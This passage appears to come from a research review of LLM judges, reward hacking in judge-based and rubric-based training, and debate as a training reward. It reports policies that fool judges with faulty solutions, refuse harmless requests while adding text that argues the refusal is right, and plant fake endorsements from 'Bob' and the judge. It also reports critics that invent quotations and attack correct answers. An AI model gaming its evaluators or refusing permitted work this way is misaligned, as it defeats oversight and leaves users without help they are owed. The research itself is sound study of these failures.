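On the first task, the judge had quoted the faulty line and praised it. On the second, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and functions with the same fault matched it. In one run, these functions ended with exactly the judge's score on the hidden tests.

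Gozel recommends first asking the judge to solve a sample of problems with known answers, a test that cost only pennies here. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. One in three is not a high rate, so the perfect result on intervals was probably partly luck. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and only four functions fooled it even without committing first.

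Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default judge prompts in eight popular software frameworks. Of the 24 prompts to which the method could apply, none had the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine had it work through the problem with the candidate answer in view, as in the version that failed in Zhou's test.

### Stronger judges for open-ended answers

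An essay or a piece of medical advice has no single answer for a judge to commit to, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of things that a good response should include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubric verdicts from either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

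On ordinary medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the rubric items. During training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of the policy's newly credited items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

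A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with gpt-oss-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred its responses when they used the rubric and the original model's when they judged without it. The trained model covered more of the points listed in the rubric but was less accurate and less concise.

### Judges that reason

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it reason before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that give only a score. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, whose scores stand in for the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores on general requests. The reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three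 policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored those policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell eventually |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell eventually |
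| 8B, reasoning, not taught the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell eventually |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers again failed to predict the results of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one with the lowest did not appear to. Larger judges that didn't reason only delayed the decline. Longer reasoning helped, and judges taught to reason in about 43 tokens produced worse policies than those that used about 980.

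The rising scores were misleading. They climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so the researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In every one, the policy had refused a harmless request and added text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

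The responses also fooled a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, this small policy beat the baseline in 89.6% of creative writing comparisons. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, won 85.2%. On a set of harder requests, the policy won only 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses won 86.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's o3. The other two policies did much worse on the benchmark.

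Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective when the gold judge does the scoring. That does not show that they produce better models, since the gold judge was itself deceived. The small judges may have picked up some of the gold judge's blind spots by learning from its reasoning, so that outputs that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. Results from the judges that reasoned without that training fit this explanation, because policies that learned to fool them did not fool the gold judge. But it would not explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, since none of the judges had learned from its reasoning.

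## Using debate as a training reward

When a judge reads only what the policy has written, training can reward the policy for any error the judge misses. Zhou expects debate to work differently because a second model can point out the error. But training also rewards the second model for its effect on the judge, so it too may learn to mislead.

### The training game

Kenton and colleagues ran the fullest test so far, published in August 2026. Their game adds one step to RLAIF:

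1. A generator solves a problem and writes out its solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short attack on it.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.
5. Training makes well-rewarded solutions and well-rewarded attacks more likely.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training never changes the judge. The generator and the critic are one model with different instructions, and about half of each training batch goes to each role. Both reason privately before they write. After training, a developer would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate.

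### Why the critic should learn too

A critic that stays fixed while the generator trains is effectively part of the judge. The generator can learn to make any kind of error that the two together miss, just as it could with a judge alone.

A critic that keeps learning can respond. Suppose the judge accepts any claim that a solution calls "well known". Solutions that rely on this become common, so a critic that asks for the missing proof starts to win, and the trick stops paying. In the ideal case, the generator ends up looking for the answer a with the highest value of

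min over c of J(a, c),

where c is a critique and J(a, c) is the share of votes the answer gets after the judge has read that critique. The best answer is the one that survives the most damaging attack.

The formula doesn't require the attack to be true. The critic's reward also comes from the judge, so if an invented error convinces the judge as easily as a real one, the reward gives the critic no incentive to look for real ones. Debate training therefore relies on real errors being easier to demonstrate than invented ones.

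### Early training experiments

The first experiments trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt produced no significant gain in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from both. They used the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side, r, to set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech:

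P(first speech is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the two speeches led to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 80%. If they led to 0.70 and 0.69, it is 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that small.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent. The consultant became more persuasive too, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

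The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant. The consultant's second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well (a correlation of 0.98) with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked specifically on the training judge.

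The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it did not have the story.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to improve the supervisor instead. They trained a weak model on questions with known answers, adding a strong model's debates as context, and then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels. They report better results on a standard set of language tasks. This approach needs some known answers at the start, whereas the DeepMind team used a frozen judge and no known answers.

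### Accuracy under debate training

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. They used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run where it supplied the reward.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Lone judge (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Declined |
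| Debate | 74.7% | Held up |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The researchers treat the answer key as an approximate upper limit and ask how much of the distance to it debate covers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

The 45% is rough because it is a ratio of two small differences, and the answer-key result comes from a single run. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be only 23%. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge.

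After the peak, accuracy with a lone judge declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The three lone-judge runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a lone judge would fail at the lower rate. Slower training is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak.

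To check whether the generator and critic were still learning, the team also pitted generators against slightly earlier and later critics. The generator improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The team saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to answer old lies.

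### What the models learned to write

The lone-judge policy learned some crude tricks. It was told that an opponent called Bob would look for errors, although this version had no Bob. The policy began to write fake comments from Bob and the judge into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed. The policy's solution gave 2⁷ = 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not remain, and it assumed that letter 9 always came next. But letter 9 could already be finished or could arrive at any point in the afternoon, so there are k + 2 possibilities when k earlier letters remain,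 and the correct total is 704. The solution also included a remark from "Bob" that the logic was sound, and the comment "Easy win". The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted 128.

During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Hacking can be less visible than this, as in Wang's experiments, where the policies exploited their judges with ordinary wrong solutions.

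These tricks did not appear in late debate training, probably because a fake endorsement from Bob does little to persuade the judge when the real Bob then disagrees. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from preventing a trick that the baseline's instructions encouraged.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It showed that a quantity could not be below about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal that bound. The critic objected that at this value, an equation that needed three real solutions had only one. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. The error was easy to miss because the generator's answer, about 15.86, was close to the true minimum of about 15.97.

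The critic also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved like a critic instructed to attack.

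Training with rewards also overrode instructions to deceive. When the researchers told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer, accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, both with debate and with a lone judge. Early in training, one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The researchers say this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a learned tendency to deceive.

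### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team also trained against the handicapped version of Flash Lite, which had to judge without reasoning and in few words. When it judged alone, its verdicts deteriorated faster than the normal judge's. They held up better with a critic, and best when the generator could also reply to the critic. The policy's accuracy improved with each added turn too. The handicapped judge with a critic and a reply was less reliable from the start than the normal judge with only a critic, but its verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate, and the policy became nearly as accurate.

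Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals helped little in debates between fixed models, but left open whether they help in training. The result with the handicapped judge suggests that rebuttals can help in training.

The debates themselves were less encouraging, as the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's replies used bold type, capitals and accusations of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. A rebuttal may help simply because the generator can deny an invented quotation before the judge votes.

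### What did not work

The researchers tried two ways to keep the policy from exploiting a lone judge. The first was to show the judge two solutions and reward the one it preferred. Comparisons had looked promising for keeping fine-tuned judges useful for longer, but in training the policy learned to exploit them faster than single verdicts, because the judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. The second was to have the policy write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the policy's reasoning.

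Debates that allowed a draw, and debates with a critic that did not learn, did no better than a judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator, though the runs were preliminary.

They also tested whether the critic would do better if it learned from the answer key. With the generator frozen, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its first verdict. Either would help explain why debate fell short of the answer-key result.

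In a separate test, the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Reward hacking came sooner, and the answer-key policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones. Rewards from a judge carried over to new problems more easily, probably because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill applies to only some. A policy could therefore learn a trick from a few exploitable prompts and use it everywhere.

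### Limiting the critic

All the main debate results depend on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues say in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, set in the instructions and enforced with a penalty that grew as critiques went further over the limit. Training was stable under all three, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

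The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, the generator's reward is always close to zero and it has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

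The limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can explain a missing case in a competition problem in 100 words, but may need far more to explain a subtle flaw in a large program or a long research report. The right limit probably depends on the task and the judge, and finding it is harder without an answer key. A critic that wins almost every debate is a warning sign, but it could mean that most of the answers are wrong.

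### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both debaters, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of the MATH competition set. The short version of the debate ended with the critique, and the longer version added a rebuttal and then a final statement from the critic.

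Accuracy on new problems rose with every kind of reward. With the Llama judge, rewards from both versions of debate worked better than those from a lone judge and worse than those from an answer key. With Qwen as its own judge, the rewards showed no clear difference, since Qwen could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone judge's prompts.

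The verdicts became much worse over the same period. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. It would first agree that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened more gradually with the stronger Qwen judge.

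A policy can improve under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the policy learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. If the critic's attacks lower both figures by 50 points, to 40% and 10%, the difference is still 30 points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
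| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points |
| Judge's accuracy if 80% of solutions are correct | 80% | 50% |

The judge's accuracy falls to chance, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the difference disappears, and so there is no incentive to be right. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

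The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one judge held up and the other did not.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy at first | Mostly within the policy's ability |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length of critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
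| Last word | Critic, or generator if there is a rebuttal | Critic |

Easy problems give a critic little reward for honesty. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, so nearly all the reward it could earn comes from attacking correct solutions. On DeepMind's problems, over a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so finding real errors earned the critic more reward.

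Kenton and colleagues think the 768-token limit was a way to weaken a policy that would otherwise have had little left to learn. If so, some of the improvement in accuracy may come from learning to reason within the limit. The limit also left the critic fewer tokens to check a solution before attacking it.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The results are also more similar than they first appear, because DeepMind's critics exploited the judge too until the team limited how much they could write. Two possible remedies are to penalise the critic when the generator shows that an objection is false, and to have both sides write their final statements at the same time.

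### Is a trained critic necessary?

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the resulting debates. The researchers then simulated training by favouring the solutions that scored best and the critiques that lowered solutions' scores the most.

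The method is called best-of-n selection: draw n solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the highest score. If there are N solutions and the worst has rank 1, the chance of keeping the solution with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the choice were random. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the researchers could set n separately for each role.

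The 28 problems covered programming, grid puzzles and computer-checkable formal proofs written in Lean. On programming, selecting solutions that a lone judge approved raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, a lone judge worked fairly well, and selection added about 20 points. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver write more reasoning worked better than debate.

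Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming with rebuttals. Much of a critic's value here may therefore come from letting the judge assess a solution several times independently.

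This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that a critic has to learn. The likeliest explanation is that best-of-n selection is a much weaker test than training. It only chooses among solutions Sonnet would have written anyway, one problem at a time, so it can't make a rare habit, such as impersonating the judge, spread to every answer. A fixed critic might therefore cope with best-of-n selection but fail under training. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and their sample was too small to detect minor benefits from a stronger critic. They had also turned off Sonnet's reasoning, so its critiques often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

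Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems, usually by giving an input on which the program failed. One program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, it returned 6. A weak critique included a calculation for this case that also gave 6, and the judge favoured the program. When a strong critique gave the correct answer as 4, the judge was certain that the program was wrong.

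The correct answer is 5, which is one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a critique whose calculation was also wrong. A critic trained on such verdicts gets as much reward for confidently stating a wrong number as for stating the correct one.

### Whether better answers are enough

Kenton and colleagues argue that it is mostly acceptable for the critic to lie, because users never see its output. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and consider the game successful if the generator's answers are correct and well behaved. But they call the quality of the critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work, because a judge that responds to capital letters may miss a subtle flaw.

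The argument is weaker when one model plays both roles. Half of the training then rewards that model for persuading a judge, sometimes with invented evidence, and the habit might spread to its other work. The team wants accurate rewards mainly to prevent a similar problem, since a model rewarded for cheating in training, for instance by altering the tests its code has to pass, may become less trustworthy in general. The team did not measure whether debate training made the models more deceptive outside debates. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory required.

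Mathematics may also be an unusually easy subject for this kind of training. A correct proof can survive a dishonest attack because the judge can check the disputed step. With a policy recommendation or a literature review, the answer that best survives a hostile critic may be one that makes few definite claims. Training would then reward caution instead of accuracy, and there would be no answer key to detect the problem. A developer could mix in some problems with known answers and track how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones, but a critic that argues honestly on those problems might still raise unfounded objections on the others.

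The critic's honesty matters more if developers also use debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest running a full debate on some of the deployed model's answers to catch bad behaviour. A critic that objects to everything would help little, because its objections would not distinguish good answers from bad ones. The check would also fail if the two roles cooperated to fool the judge. Debate training is meant to prevent this by starting with models that don't already collude and rewarding each role only at the other's expense.
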